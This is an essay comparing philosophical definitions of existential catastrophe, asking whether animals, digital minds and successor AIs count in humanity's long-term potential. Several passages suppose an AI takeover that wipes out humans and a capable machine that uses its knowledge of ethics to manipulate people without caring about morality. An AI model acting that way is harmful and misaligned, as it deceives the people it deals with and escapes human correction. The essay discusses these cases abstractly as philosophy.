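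Several writers on longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, think a note is far too little. *Longtermism and Animals* (Browning and Veit, 2025) includes Bostrom's paper in work that focuses on humans and overlooks other animals. *Animals and Longtermism* makes a similar criticism and distinguishes the danger that people will go on using animals as resources from the danger that natural animal suffering will spread. *Should Longtermists Mostly Think About Animals?* argues that, on certain utilitarian assumptions, most of the value of preventing existential risks lies in preserving animal life, or in preserving humans so that they can reduce wild animals' suffering.

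The complaint does not refute Bostrom's definition, which leaves open what is desirable, but it fairly describes his emphasis. His example of a future that almost everyone would recognise as flawed is a small human population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technology that nobody uses. The example includes damage to the ecosystem, but the misery it describes is human.

Bostrom's diagram of risks is also hard to reconcile with note 23. It plots the scope of a risk, from one person up to all or almost all future human generations, against its severity. Severity runs from "imperceptible" through "endurable" to "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. Existential risks go in the corner where scope and severity are greatest. The loss of one species of beetle appears as an imperceptible risk, a rating that presumably leaves out the effect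 on the beetles themselves.

If humans flourish while wild animals suffer, no human has been crushed, so the case doesn't belong in that corner. Yet under note 23 it could still be an existential catastrophe. We can reconcile the two by counting the animals as part of the population at risk or by treating any enormous shortfall in value as crushing, though Bostrom does neither explicitly.

### Hellish severity

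In note 6, Bostrom extends both axes of the diagram. He adds "hellish" at the far end of severity because some theories of value allow for states much worse than death, and he gives horrible incurable diseases as an example. He adds "cosmic" at the far end of scope for disasters after which our region of the universe could no longer produce "intelligent or self-aware beings". He prints both words in brackets on the diagram but does not develop either category.

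The phrase "or self-aware" appears to cover more beings than note 13 does, since a creature might be aware of itself without being able to develop science. Self-awareness also differs from sentience, because an animal could feel pain without having any concept of itself. The loss of all such animals would not be cosmic in Bostrom's sense if self-aware beings could still arise.

Hellish severity would be the natural category for the worst versions of the exploited minds. Without it, they fall into the same class as much milder failures. A future of unfeeling machines has no value on the view Bostrom has in mind, and a future of endless torture has negative value. Both are flawed realizations because they achieve only a small part of what was possible, although the torture future is enormously worse. Definitions centred on suffering distinguish the two directly.

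### How much of the potential is digital?

Bostrom's estimates of future lives indicate how much the value judgment could matter. His smallest estimate is 10¹⁶ lives on Earth alone, or 10¹⁸ years of life if each lasts a century.

For the accessible universe, he assumes that one planet for every thousand stars could support a billion people for a billion years. That gives 10¹⁸ years of life per planet, the same as for the Earth, so his total of 10³⁴ years implies 10¹⁶ planets and about 10¹⁹ stars.

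The digital estimate counts emulated brains running on computers instead of biological humans living on planets. Bostrom assumes that a star could power 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain performs 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ emulated brains at once. If stars last five billion years on average, each supports 5 × 10³⁴ years of emulated life, which is more than biological humans would get from the whole accessible universe. With 10¹⁹ stars, the total is 5 × 10⁵³ years, which rounds to his 10⁵⁴.

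Bostrom also says that 10⁵⁴ years of emulated life are equivalent to 10⁷¹ basic operations. This looks like a slip. Multiplying 10⁵⁴ by 10¹⁷ does give 10⁷¹, but the first number is in years and the second is per second. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the calculation should be:

10⁵⁴ years × 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds per year × 10¹⁷ operations per second ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁸ operations

Working forward from the number of stars gives nearly the same answer, about 1.6 × 10⁷⁸. So the estimate of life-years is consistent with its assumptions, and only the number of operations is wrong, by a factor of about thirty million. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* seems to include the missing conversion from years to seconds. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion of one of its chapters, the book equates 10⁸⁵ operations with 10⁵⁸ emulated lives, or 10²⁷ operations per life. That is close to the roughly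 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a century at 10¹⁷ operations a second.

The slip doesn't affect the comparison between digital and biological life, since all of Bostrom's estimates are far larger for digital life. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that our local supercluster of galaxies could hold 10²³ biological humans, or run 10³⁸ emulated human lives each century, a ratio of 10¹⁵. The 2013 ratio is 10²⁰, mostly because Bostrom had lowered his estimate of how many people could live around an average star. Bostrom and colleagues give 10³⁵ biological lives and 10⁵⁸ digital ones, a ratio of 10²³.

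All of this assumes that a computer can be conscious. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, endorse that assumption, which they call the substrate-independence thesis, though they offer their propositions "very tentatively". If it is false, the same computers could run for the same five billion years without being conscious, and the future with the most apparent life-years would be the case of the unconscious successors. But doubt alone does not restore the importance of biological life, because even a 1% chance of digital consciousness gives an expected 10⁵² life-years, which is 10¹⁸ times the biological total.

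The minds in these estimates are emulated humans, so they both hold the potential and benefit from its use. The same computers could run simpler minds. A mouse has roughly a thousandth as many neurons as a person, so the computing power for one emulated human could, at a crude guess, run a thousand emulated mice. If a happy mouse is worth more than a thousandth of a happy human, the best use of Earth-originating intelligent life's potential might be to fill the universe with creatures that are not intelligent.

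The estimates also count years of life without measuring how good they are. In 2003 Bostrom called it a weak assumption that the lives would be worth living, since any civilisation able to colonise the supercluster could probably provide decent conditions. But it might not do so. Bostrom is more careful in the passage from *Superintelligence* in *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*, where he represents the happiness of each life as a single teardrop of joy and ends by stressing that we must make sure these "truly are tears of joy".

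Bostrom and colleagues use "mind crime" for computations that are morally wrong in themselves, for example because they contain sentient minds that someone is mistreating. Such minds might be hidden inside a processor, without a face or voice to show distress, and might be cheap to create in vast numbers. Bostrom and Shulman add that consent may not protect even very capable minds. If employers want compliant workers, one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass.

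### How bad, and for how long?

The case of the exploited minds is an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition only if it is both irremediable and dismal. (If humanity in that case never reaches technological maturity, it is permanent stagnation anyway, and the misery is irrelevant to the classification.)

"Irremediably" means that nobody could feasibly correct the flaw later. If humans could free the minds at any time but never chose to, the flaw would, taken literally, be remediable and the future would not be a catastrophe, even though the misery would never end. It makes more sense to call a flaw irremediable if values or institutions have become so fixed that people will never correct it.

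Misery that eventually ends can last a very long time without meeting the condition. Bostrom warns against giving too much weight to what happens soon after maturity, because a civilisation would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually control. A million years of slavery followed by freedom and reform would be an atrocity far worse than any in history, but it would probably not be an existential catastrophe.

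Bostrom doesn't say how small a fraction of the possible value makes a future dismal. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 100 points, and the humans in our case enjoy lives worth 60. If the minds' misery subtracts 5 points, the remaining 55 are more than half of what was possible, so the future isn't dismal in his sense. If it subtracts 58, only 2 are left, and the future is a flawed realization. Anyone who denies that human happiness can make up for torture will reject the subtraction and may call both futures dismal.

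By the same standard, a future with no misery can still count as a failure. If biological humans spread through the accessible universe and live 10³⁴ wonderful years but never create digital minds, the result is dismal on a view that simply adds up good years of life, because they achieve only one part in 10²⁰ of the life-years on Bostrom's larger estimate.

A rich civilisation might find it easier to stop exploiting animals than to stop exploiting digital minds. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares mostly about people's desire for meat and only slightly about animals. In a poor society the planner allows factory farming, but once society is rich enough, even this slight concern is enough to end it. Wealth might not help digital workers in the same way. If their misery makes production cheaper, places that protect them could lose business to places that do not.

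If the animals are lost, civilisation recovers, so this is not extinction, and it is stagnation only if humanity never reaches maturity. The remaining category is flawed realization, and whether the loss fits it depends heavily on the size of the human future. *Longtermism and animals*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of Browning and Veit's chapter, cites estimates of up to 10¹⁵ fish and other aquatic vertebrates alive today. If Earth kept that many for a billion years, they would live 10²⁴ years in total. Even if each of those years were worth as much as a human one, the total would be a ten-billionth of Bostrom's estimate for biological humans across the universe, and a far smaller fraction of his estimate for digital minds. Losing the animals would not make the future dismal by that measure.

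If humanity never leaves the Earth, the comparison reverses. Humans would live 10¹⁸ years in total, and the fish a million times as many. Even if a year of fish life had a thousandth of the value of a human year, the fish would account for 99.9% of the total value, provided their lives were good on the whole. If their lives are mostly miserable, their disappearance would be an improvement by the same calculation.

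Some people think the variety of species matters apart from any animal's welfare. Bostrom discusses an event that reduces biodiversity without affecting "humans or any other morally considerable beings". He says that if we are unsure whether this would be bad but sure it would not be good, we have reason to prefer that it not happen. He applies the same reasoning to existential risks, which can include outcomes that we reasonably judge *might* be existentially bad. So the loss of the animals could count as an existential risk for someone who is unsure how much other species matter, but only if they take seriously the possibility that most of the future's value depends on those species. The loss would also have to be impossible to remedy, and a technologically mature civilisation might be able to recreate many species from stored DNA.

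## What Ord means by humanity in "humanity's longterm potential"

On page 37 of *The Precipice*, Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. He includes a permanent collapse after which people can still flourish in very minor ways, or keep a remote chance of recovery, provided that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". He deliberately leaves the threshold vague. But he insists that the threat must be to humanity as a whole, and he doesn't want people to use the term for a threat to one country or culture.

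On the next two pages, Ord explains that he names humanity because, as far as we know, only humans are "responsive to moral reasons and moral argument". Humans can look at the world and choose what is best, and if they fail, this "upwards force" will vanish. He denies that only humans count, and he does not mean to exclude the environment, animals, whatever comes after *Homo sapiens*, or life on other worlds. He adds that if we "somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents", his word "humanity" should include them.

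Ord therefore counts a new kind of being as part of humanity if it is a moral agent that we brought about, whether or not it has human DNA. A being that can suffer but is not a moral agent does not qualify.

### The argument from moral agency

Ord doesn't set out his reasoning in steps, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Humanity's potential is what humanity can achieve through the combined actions of its members.
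2. The value of those actions depends on their effects on non-humans as well as on humans.
3. Only moral agents can work out what is best and steer towards it.
4. Humans are the only moral agents we know of, though we may create others.

So humanity, together with any moral agents it creates, holds the potential, and all other sentient beings are beneficiaries.

Ord's comparison of humanity to a child makes it less obvious that potential is a matter of achievement. A child has potential, he says, because a wonderful life lies open to her. Some of what makes that life wonderful, such as being loved, will not be her own doing. A calf will never achieve much, but a good life may lie open to it too, which it loses if it is slaughtered. In this passive sense, every sentient being has potential. Ord needs the active sense, in which potential is the capacity to achieve things. He has a reason to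 prefer it, because a herd of cattle cannot cure a disease or deflect an asteroid, so its long-term future depends on luck or on others.

Ord suggests that we sometimes think of humanity as a single agent, as we do with companies and nations. Kritika Maheshwari replies in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, that humanity is fragmented and disorganised. She adds that it has no procedure for making decisions as a group, and philosophers commonly treat having one as a hallmark of group agency.

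This is true, but the combined actions of many people can achieve something they never decided on as a group. English speakers produced English that way. The lack of a decision procedure is a bigger problem for the claim about steering. Eight billion people might each respond to moral reasons and still end up in an arms race that none of them wanted.

The claim that *only* moral agents can steer towards what is best also needs careful wording, because good things can happen without them. Natural selection produced animals capable of enjoyment long before anyone could think about right and wrong. Greaves notes that human extinction and a takeover by AI that feels nothing need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI then creates many beings with very good lives. The AI might do this for no moral reason.

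Moral agents are better able to correct mistakes. Suppose a machine fills the galaxy with contented mice because its makers gave it that goal, but the mice turn out to be in pain, or contentment turns out not to be all that matters. A moral agent could see this as a reason to stop, while the machine would keep making mice. This seems the best defence of Ord's criterion. It also fits his view that our descendants will probably be much wiser than we are, and that we should leave them able to choose.

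People who can respond to moral reasons often don't. Many accept that factory farming is cruel and still buy its products. But Ord can point to the campaigns for animal rights and against slavery, which he cites as cases of citizens taking up the plight of others, and no other species is known to have campaigned on behalf of a different one.

Even if all four steps are right, they don't show that the potential is *humanity's*. In the earlier example of the orphan's trust, only the trustees can sell the house, but the money is for the child. Someone could likewise accept every step and still say that the potential belongs to all sentient life on Earth, though only moral agents can realise it. Ord comes close to this when he considers the possibility that Earth is the only place with life, which would make humans the only beings able to look after that life, protect it from natural disasters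 and eventually help it flourish across the universe. The argument is a good reason to mention moral agents, but it doesn't rule out naming a wider group.

### What an ordinary reader would take from the word

Ord mostly uses "humanity" in its usual sense, the human species, though his definition alone doesn't make this clear. He opens the book by saying that "Humanity is about two hundred thousand years old", and soon gives *Homo sapiens* the same age. He also describes "a species precariously close to self-destruction". He dedicates the book to the hundred billion people before us, the seven billion now alive and the trillions to come.

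A reader who has reached page 37 therefore has good reason to think that the definition is about *Homo sapiens*. Page 38 corrects this, but people who see the definition quoted elsewhere may never learn of the correction. Their reading would be right for now, because all known moral agents are human, but it could mislead them about the future. They might assume that a machine could never belong to humanity, or that the treatment of animals has no effect on how much potential humanity has.

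Old statutes similarly used "he" in the text and stated elsewhere that "he" includes "she". Lawyers knew where to look, but other readers could easily misunderstand. Ord is sometimes more explicit. Convergence Analysis found the phrase "humanity (or our descendants)" on page 382 and a similar one on page 395.

Ord's gloss only adds members to "humanity". Newborn babies do not respond to moral reasons, but they are human, and nothing on pages 38 and 39 suggests leaving them out. A computer program with the mental abilities of a newborn would not be included, because it is neither human nor a moral agent.

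### Potential as the futures that remain open

Ord uses "humanity's longterm potential" to mean the set of all possible futures that remain open to humanity. This includes anything humanity could achieve, even by means nobody has invented yet. Our choices can close off some of these futures, but they can't add new ones, because any future we could reach later was already in the set. A loss of potential is therefore always permanent, so Ord doesn't need the word "permanent" in his definition of existential risk, whereas Bostrom includes it in his.

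Maheshwari objects that the set also contains futures full of genocide, war and mass suffering. If extinction is bad because it destroys the whole set, then it is bad partly because it rules out those futures, which is an odd conclusion. Maheshwari suggests either restricting humanity's potential to the good futures or saying that extinction is bad because humanity loses the chance to fulfil its *positive* potential.

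Both repairs require somebody to sort the good futures from the bad. On Ord's gloss, anyone judging a future in which people thrive for a billion years and keep trillions of animals in cages has to take the animals into account.

Ord is partly protected from the objection because he does not claim that every open future adds to our potential. According to Convergence Analysis, he deliberately avoids defining how the set of possible futures determines that potential. Greaves finds two possible definitions in note 4 on page 301 of Ord's book. Potential could be the value of the best future that remains possible, or the value we could expect if humanity followed the best possible course of action.

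Suppose three futures are open to humanity, worth 100, 10 and −50, on a scale where extinction is worth 0. If potential is the value of the best open future, humanity's potential is 100. A dictatorship that rules out the best future reduces it to 10. A treaty that rules out the worst leaves it at 100, although fewer futures remain open. Losing a terrible future doesn't reduce potential on this measure, so Maheshwari's objection no longer applies.

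Good futures hardly ever become strictly impossible, which is a problem for this measure. Greaves points out that even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom for atom. If we dismiss this as too unlikely to matter, we are already weighing futures by their probability, and Greaves concludes that we might as well talk about expected value.

Greaves also rejects the other candidate, since many existential catastrophes are catastrophes precisely because we don't expect humanity to follow the best course. If a dictator had total control of the world, the best possible course would presumably include the dictator stepping down tomorrow. On this measure, humanity would have lost very little potential, even if the dictator intended to stay.

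Any such measure also needs a way to value a single future. Ord (2023), in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, represents humanity's future as a curve showing how its value changes over time. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, and the area between two curves is the value of moving from one to the other. To fit the gloss in *The Precipice*, the height of the curve must reflect what humans do to other beings as well as how humans themselves are doing. A century in which every human was rich and happy could then have negative value because of the suffering humans caused to farm animals and digital minds.

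Some people expect most of the curve to be below zero. Suppose the future worth 100 has a 1% chance and the one worth −50 has a 99% chance. The average is −48.5, so extinction looks like an improvement, even though it destroys a potential of 100 if we measure potential by the best future. Ord replies that even these pessimists have reason to prevent a permanent dictatorship, a point Greaves also makes. Ord adds that finding out whether humanity's future is good or bad would be extremely valuable, so we should protect humanity at least until we know more.

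The second reply relies on people acting on what they find out. If our descendants discovered that their prosperity depended on the misery of digital minds, they would have strong reasons to stop, but also strong reasons to ignore what they had found. Ord's case for waiting is good only if there is a decent chance that people would act on the moral reasons in such cases.

### Are Ord's and Bostrom's definitions equivalent?

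Greaves calls the two definitions "essentially equivalent". Ord doesn't mention extinction separately, but he doesn't need to, since an extinct humanity has no potential left. Greaves considers the difference between "humanity" and "Earth-originating intelligent life" superficial, because Ord makes clear on page 38 that he uses "humanity" to mean something like the longer phrase.

This summary is reasonable for most purposes, and "something like" marks it as approximate. But on page 38 Ord gives moral agency as his reason for naming humans, whereas Bostrom's test is whether a being can develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. A machine might pass Bostrom's test without caring about right and wrong.

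Such a machine might know a lot about ethics. It could predict what people would say about lying or cruelty, and use the predictions to manipulate them, without treating the cruelty of an action as a reason not to do it. It would not be responsive to moral reasons in Ord's sense, so he would not count it as part of humanity, though Bostrom would count it as intelligent life.

The definitions compare as follows:

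| Being | Can it belong to the holder for Bostrom? | Can it belong to the holder for Ord? |
|---|---|---|
| Capable AI that we built and that responds to moral reasons | Yes | Yes |
| Capable AI that we built and that is indifferent to moral reasons | Yes | No |
| Sentient but simple digital mind | No | No |
| Intelligent species that evolves on Earth after us | Yes if we read him literally, no if he requires descent | No |
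| Alien moral agent | No | No |

If the indifferent machine wiped us out, Bostrom and Ord would usually both call it an existential catastrophe, but for different reasons. Bostrom's definition requires a judgment about the machine's civilisation, unless we ignore the machine when deciding whether intelligent life has survived. On Ord's definition, humanity would have ended because no moral agents would be left. The lack of moral agents also explains why the giant calculator on Bostrom's 2002 list of extinctions doesn't count as a survivor.

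The two definitions can disagree if the machine does good by accident. In the galaxy of contented mice, nothing might go wrong, and the mice's happiness might make for an excellent future. There need not then be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, because Earth-originating intelligent life has survived as the machine and developed in a desirable way. On Ord's definition there could still be one, because the last beings able to push for anything better have gone.

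Even here Ord's view isn't completely clear. He says that humanity's potential is what it can achieve through its actions, and building the machine was one of those actions. Perhaps humanity could fulfil its potential by setting up a wonderful future that contains no moral agents, much as a person can leave an endowment that does good for centuries after their death. But nobody would remain to correct mistakes, which is a strong reason not to try it.

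A simple digital mind that feels pleasure and pain but can't understand a moral reason is a beneficiary under either definition. Ord's gloss sets no minimum size or intelligence for a being whose welfare matters, so a trillion such minds could make an enormous difference to the value of the future. But if the last people died, humanity would end even if these minds kept running on solar power and were happy.

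Ord's gloss also fairly clearly excludes the later species, because the moral agents it includes are those that *we* "give rise to". If people genetically engineered raccoons to be moral agents and then died out, the raccoons would inherit humanity's potential. Raccoons that evolved the same abilities by themselves fifty million years later would not, because we would have contributed to their evolution only by dying out.

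Why the history should matter so much is harder to explain. Ord says he worries that the capacity to push towards what is best will vanish from the world, but the evolved raccoons would bring it back. If there were alien moral agents elsewhere, it would never have vanished. He says that *if* we are the only moral agents in the universe, our failure would destroy the possibility of all moral action as well as our own potential. This is an additional reason to care about human extinction, but it doesn't explain why the potential is ours if other moral agents exist.

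Greaves ends up reading "humanity" in these definitions differently, as short for "Earth-originating intelligent sentient life". A machine that could suffer but was indifferent to morality would qualify under this reading but fail Ord's test. A machine that could respond to moral reasons without feeling anything would pass Ord's test but not qualify under Greaves's reading.

### Successors, exploited minds and lost animals

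The machines in the conscious successors case are conscious and flourishing, but they may not be moral agents. If they can argue about justice and change their behaviour as a result, humanity in Ord's sense continues even with no humans left, though the way the humans died might still be a monstrous crime. If the machines are happy but, like dogs, can't reason about justice, humanity's potential was lost when the last human died, however long the happiness lasts.

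Moral agency doesn't guarantee a good future either. Torres's religious zealots, who copy a human mind and then destroy everyone else, seem to count as part of humanity on this test, since their minds work like ours. But humanity can lose its potential while its members survive. Convergence Analysis quotes Ord's examples of "desired dystopias", terrible futures that people might choose, including a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion.

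Another is a world where we deliberately replace ourselves with something we don't realise is much less valuable, "such as machines incapable of feeling". This covers a version of the unconscious successors. Ord doesn't say whether such machines could be moral agents, but it makes no difference to the result, because humanity has ended if they can't be and otherwise continues in a form he considers much less valuable.

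Humanity can fail to use its potential without losing it. As with Bostrom's "irremediably", it matters whether people could still stop exploiting the digital minds. If they could, the better future stays open and humanity's potential is intact. Ord allows for awful futures without an existential catastrophe, in which people go on harming one another or waste their time without doing anything good. Presumably they might also go on harming digital minds.

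Ord's desired dystopias include worlds that "forever fail to recognise some key form of harm or injustice". If the exploitation is locked in, it fits that description almost exactly, even though the humans are thriving and nothing dramatic may ever have happened. Ord also says that merely locking in the present state of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe if our potential greatly exceeds it, so permanently continuing today's farming could be part of such a catastrophe.

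Still, as with Bostrom's "dismally", the misery has to outweigh nearly everything else. Ord describes an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation survives in a terrible form, as having "little or no value". His gloss ensures that the animals count for something but doesn't specify how much.

The loss of the animals would normally fall outside the definition. Ord excludes dark ages of "the natural world" as well as those of humanity. In this case civilisation recovers, the moral agents survive, and most of what they could achieve remains possible. Some futures are lost, including those in which people help today's species spread beyond Earth. But Ord hopes that a surviving humanity could repair ecosystems it has damaged, and it might be able to bring some of the animals back.

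Ord notes that humanity could in theory die out because everyone decided not to have children. Nobody would die early, and the animals might do very well. Ord's definition would still count this as an existential catastrophe, because humanity's potential would be lost, but it would not count the deaths of nearly all the world's animals as one.

### Humanity's descendants, or all the value in the universe?

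*Existential risks are not just about humanity*, a 2020 post for Convergence Analysis, tries putting Ord's explanation into the definition itself. The expanded version describes the destruction of the long-term potential that humanity "(or its 'descendants')" has "to cause morally valuable outcomes". This wording makes it obvious that animals and digital minds can be beneficiaries, because what happens to them can make an outcome morally valuable. The post doesn't recommend the change overall, because the longer version sounds weirder and has less emotional force.

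The expanded version also loses Ord's restriction to moral agents, since "descendants" could include a machine that we built and that is indifferent to moral reasons. The companion post from Convergence Analysis uses a narrower idea when it discusses extinction, referring to a descendant "which we'd be happy to be replaced by". But people might be happy to be replaced by the wrong thing, such as the machines that can't feel in Ord's example.

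The 2020 post considers a more radical alternative, which defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of the universe's long-term potential for value. This definition doesn't have to specify who counts as humanity or its descendants. Convergence Analysis rejects it because moral agents unrelated to us may exist now or later, in which case human extinction might not count as an existential catastrophe.

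Suppose humanity's future is worth 100 and alien civilisations elsewhere will produce 900 whatever we do. Human extinction then removes a tenth of the universe's potential, which is far less than the vast majority. If the aliens would also move into our part of the universe and produce 90 there, the loss is 10 out of 1,000. If the definition referred to the universe's potential, whether human extinction was an existential catastrophe would therefore depend on what aliens would do.

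Keeping humanity in the definition has the opposite oddity, because our extinction is then an existential catastrophe in every version of the example, even though it may not be very bad. The net loss is 10 if the aliens would make good use of our part of the universe, and 150 if they would fill it with misery worth −50. In principle, an existential catastrophe might not be bad at all, if the aliens did better than we would have done.

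Convergence Analysis accepts this oddity, partly to stay consistent with the established definitions. It also argues that unrelated moral agents should make little practical difference to how much we value reducing existential risk. Such agents may not exist, we can't tell whether their actions would be good or bad on balance, and other considerations seem far more relevant to our decisions.

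## Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, which names no subject

Ord had already helped to write a definition that avoids the question of who belongs to humanity, because it doesn't mention humanity. In the four-page report of 2015, Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider two existing definitions, find a case that each handles badly, and propose this one instead.

### From "our descendants" to nobody

The simple definition, on which the catastrophe is "the end of existence of our descendants", does have a subject, and it is fairly broad. "Our descendants" would include people who evolved into something other than *Homo sapiens*, but not a species that evolved from raccoons. It might also include machines that we built, though Cotton-Barratt and Ord don't define "descendants".

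They move on from this definition because it puts the catastrophe too late in Example A, where a supervolcano eventually ends a dictatorship. Our descendants exist throughout the dictatorship, so the problem is the word "existence" rather than "our descendants". Cotton-Barratt and Ord could have kept "our descendants" and written about the end of their prospects instead.

Bostrom's 2013 definition handles Example A, since the dictatorship destroys the potential for desirable development as soon as it takes over. When Cotton-Barratt and Ord explain this, they replace "its" in Bostrom's phrase "its potential" with "[humanity's]". This changes whose potential is lost, because "its" referred to Earth-originating intelligent life. Writers often make such changes to fit a quotation into a sentence, and this one does no harm here, because a dictatorship over all humans is a disaster for either subject.

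In Example B, a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth, and there is only a slight chance that humanity will ever escape. Bostrom's definition requires a permanent loss, which makes the takeover hard to classify. If we don't count it as an existential catastrophe, we exclude something that we have the same reasons to avoid as any other existential catastrophe. If we do count it, and people later escape and recover, the loss was not permanent after all. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential "isn't binary" and define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value".

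Suppose a free future is worth 100 and a future under the regime is worth nothing. If the chance of escape is 5%, the takeover reduces expected value from 100 to 5. If the regime later closes off the last way out, expected value falls from 5 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as a second existential catastrophe because it eliminates the remaining expected value, though this loss is far smaller than the first.

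Cotton-Barratt and Ord could have kept the subject and handled Example B equally well by writing "a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future". Greaves later added words to that effect. Perhaps Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought the subject was too obvious to mention, since both of their examples are about people living under a dictatorship.

### "Whatever it is we care about"

Cotton-Barratt and Ord admit that their definition depends heavily on its last two words. By "value" they mean "whatever it is we care about and want in the world", and they compare this to Bostrom's "desirable future development". The comparison is fair for dystopias but not for extinction. Bostrom's definition covers every premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, however good or bad the extinction is. Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's 2015 definition, we can't classify even an extinction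 until we know what we value.

Two hypothetical people, Hana and Sam, use the definition and agree about every fact and every probability. Hana cares only about the lives of biological humans. Sam cares about the welfare of all sentient beings and gives equal weight to equal amounts of it, whether in a person, a hen or a program.

| Test case | Hana | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious successors | Catastrophe | Probably not, and perhaps a gain |
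| Unconscious successors | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Exploited minds | Not a catastrophe | Catastrophe, if the misery cancels enough of the value |
| Loss of the animals | Not a catastrophe | Depends on how much value the animals' lives would have added |
| Later species | Catastrophe | Depends on how likely the new species was |

They clearly agree only about the unconscious successors, and for different reasons. Hana regrets that there are no more humans, and Sam regrets that the machines feel nothing.

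Suppose the machines that succeed us are conscious, and that humans and machines would have shared the future, with machines having 99% of the welfare in it. If humans die out, Hana loses everything she values and Sam loses 1% of what he values. Sam may lose nothing if the machines make good use of the space and energy humans would have used. He can still think that killing eight billion people was the worst crime in history.

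Hana and Sam disagree most about the exploited minds. Hana sees humanity thriving, and if the minds' forced labour makes people richer, she may even see an improvement. For Sam, expected value can fall below zero. If it drops from 100 to −300, the loss is four times the original value, much worse than an extinction that leaves nothing behind. Both count as existential catastrophes, but the size of the loss distinguishes them, as Bostrom's undeveloped "hellish" category was meant to do.

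The misery doesn't have to last, either. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, more than are expected to live after 2200, and tortures them all. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal. This could reduce expected value as much as human extinction would, so it could count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks we might want to add a condition of permanence to exclude such cases, because the catastrophes that worry people in practice all involve lasting damage. If the victims were digital minds, Sam would count the case unless that condition were added, and Hana wouldn't count it either way.

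Sam's answer about the later species is a matter of degree. In the earlier example, a new technological species would eventually appear in 40% of cases after the virus and in 5% after the asteroid. If its future would be as good as ours, the virus eliminates 60% of expected value and the asteroid 95%. Both losses are probably large enough for the events to count as existential catastrophes. If the new species appears, expected value rises again, just as it does when people escape from the regime in Example B. So Sam doesn't need to decide whether intelligent life went extinct and came back, or whether raccoons count as our cousins.

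Sam could accept Greaves's argument that, even from an impartial point of view, human extinction would plausibly reduce expected value far more than the extinction of any other species now on Earth. Greaves's reasons are that humans have a greater capacity for well-being than most animals, and that only humans have a realistic prospect of settling other planets. These reasons depend on what humans can do and feel, so they would apply equally to machines with the same abilities.

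### A great gain before anyone existed

The 2015 report also defines an opposite to existential catastrophe, the *existential eucatastrophe*, as an event after which there is much more expected value than before. The escape from the regime in Example B would be an existential eucatastrophe. *Existential hope* is the chance of such an event. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden turn for the better that often comes at the end of a fairy tale.

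Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the world has probably already had at least one existential eucatastrophe, the origin of life, when the expected value of the planet's future "may have become much bigger". They add multicellular life and intelligence, to the extent that these were not inevitable. They also count getting past any "great filter", Robin Hanson's term for a step so improbable that few planets get past it. If only one in a thousand planets like the early Earth ever produced life, and nothing of value could happen without it, then the origin of life multiplied the expected value of the Earth's future by a thousand.

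When those cells appeared, there was nothing that could feel, and no humanity or Earth-originating intelligent life whose potential could grow. The 2015 definitions still apply, because they need only a future that could go better or worse. They also cover losses. An impact that sterilised the Earth three billion years ago would have destroyed all the expected value of life here, so it would have been an existential catastrophe, even though it killed only microbes. Bostrom's definition could not include it, because there was no intelligent life to go extinct or lose its potential.

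Nobody was there to expect anything, so the probabilities can't be those of someone living at the time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord specify objective probabilities, though mainly for another reason. Announcing the report on the forum LessWrong, one of them explained that they didn't want bad news to count as a catastrophe. If astronomers discover that a comet is about to hit the Earth, our estimate of the future's value falls sharply, but the comet was already on its way. The same author tentatively suggested that an objective probability is something like an average of the probabilities that many hypothetical observers would assign.

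The value, however, is "deliberately subjective". When we call the origin of life a eucatastrophe, we are judging an event from about four billion years ago by what we care about now. Hana and Sam might both be glad it happened. Someone who thinks that wild animal suffering has always outweighed everything good on Earth, and always will, would call it a catastrophe.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also differ from Bostrom over things that never happen. They point out that his definition measures us against the best future open to us, so merely missing a eucatastrophe counts as a catastrophe. They find it more natural to think about events than non-events. If a planet stays lifeless for billions of years, they would call this a failure to achieve a eucatastrophe, not one long catastrophe.

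This matters for wild animals. Bostrom allows that a technologically mature civilisation that never helped them might have a flawed future. On the 2015 definition, never helping them is probably not an event, so it would be a missed eucatastrophe rather than a catastrophe. Greaves makes a similar point about never settling space, but adds that an event that made settlement much less likely could still be a catastrophe. Similarly, Sam could count a permanent global ban on helping wild animals as a catastrophe.

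Risk and hope can also be two descriptions of the same uncertainty, as a simple model from Greaves shows. Suppose there is an even chance that governments will give digital minds lasting legal protection. For Sam, the future is worth 100 with protection and 10 without it, so its expected value is 55. Protection would raise this to 100, and a permanent refusal would lower it to 10. Anyone who makes protection more likely therefore both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. If protection were already 99% likely, the expected value would be 99.1. Granting it would then add less than one point, while refusing it would still lower the value to 10. For Hana, neither decision matters unless it affects humans.

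### Who are "we"?

The advantage of the 2015 definition is that its wording excludes no being. Nobody has to decide whether an emulated mouse is intelligent, whether a machine responds to moral reasons, or whether copying a mind counts as descent. The definition won't need revising if someone builds a kind of mind that no philosopher has thought of.

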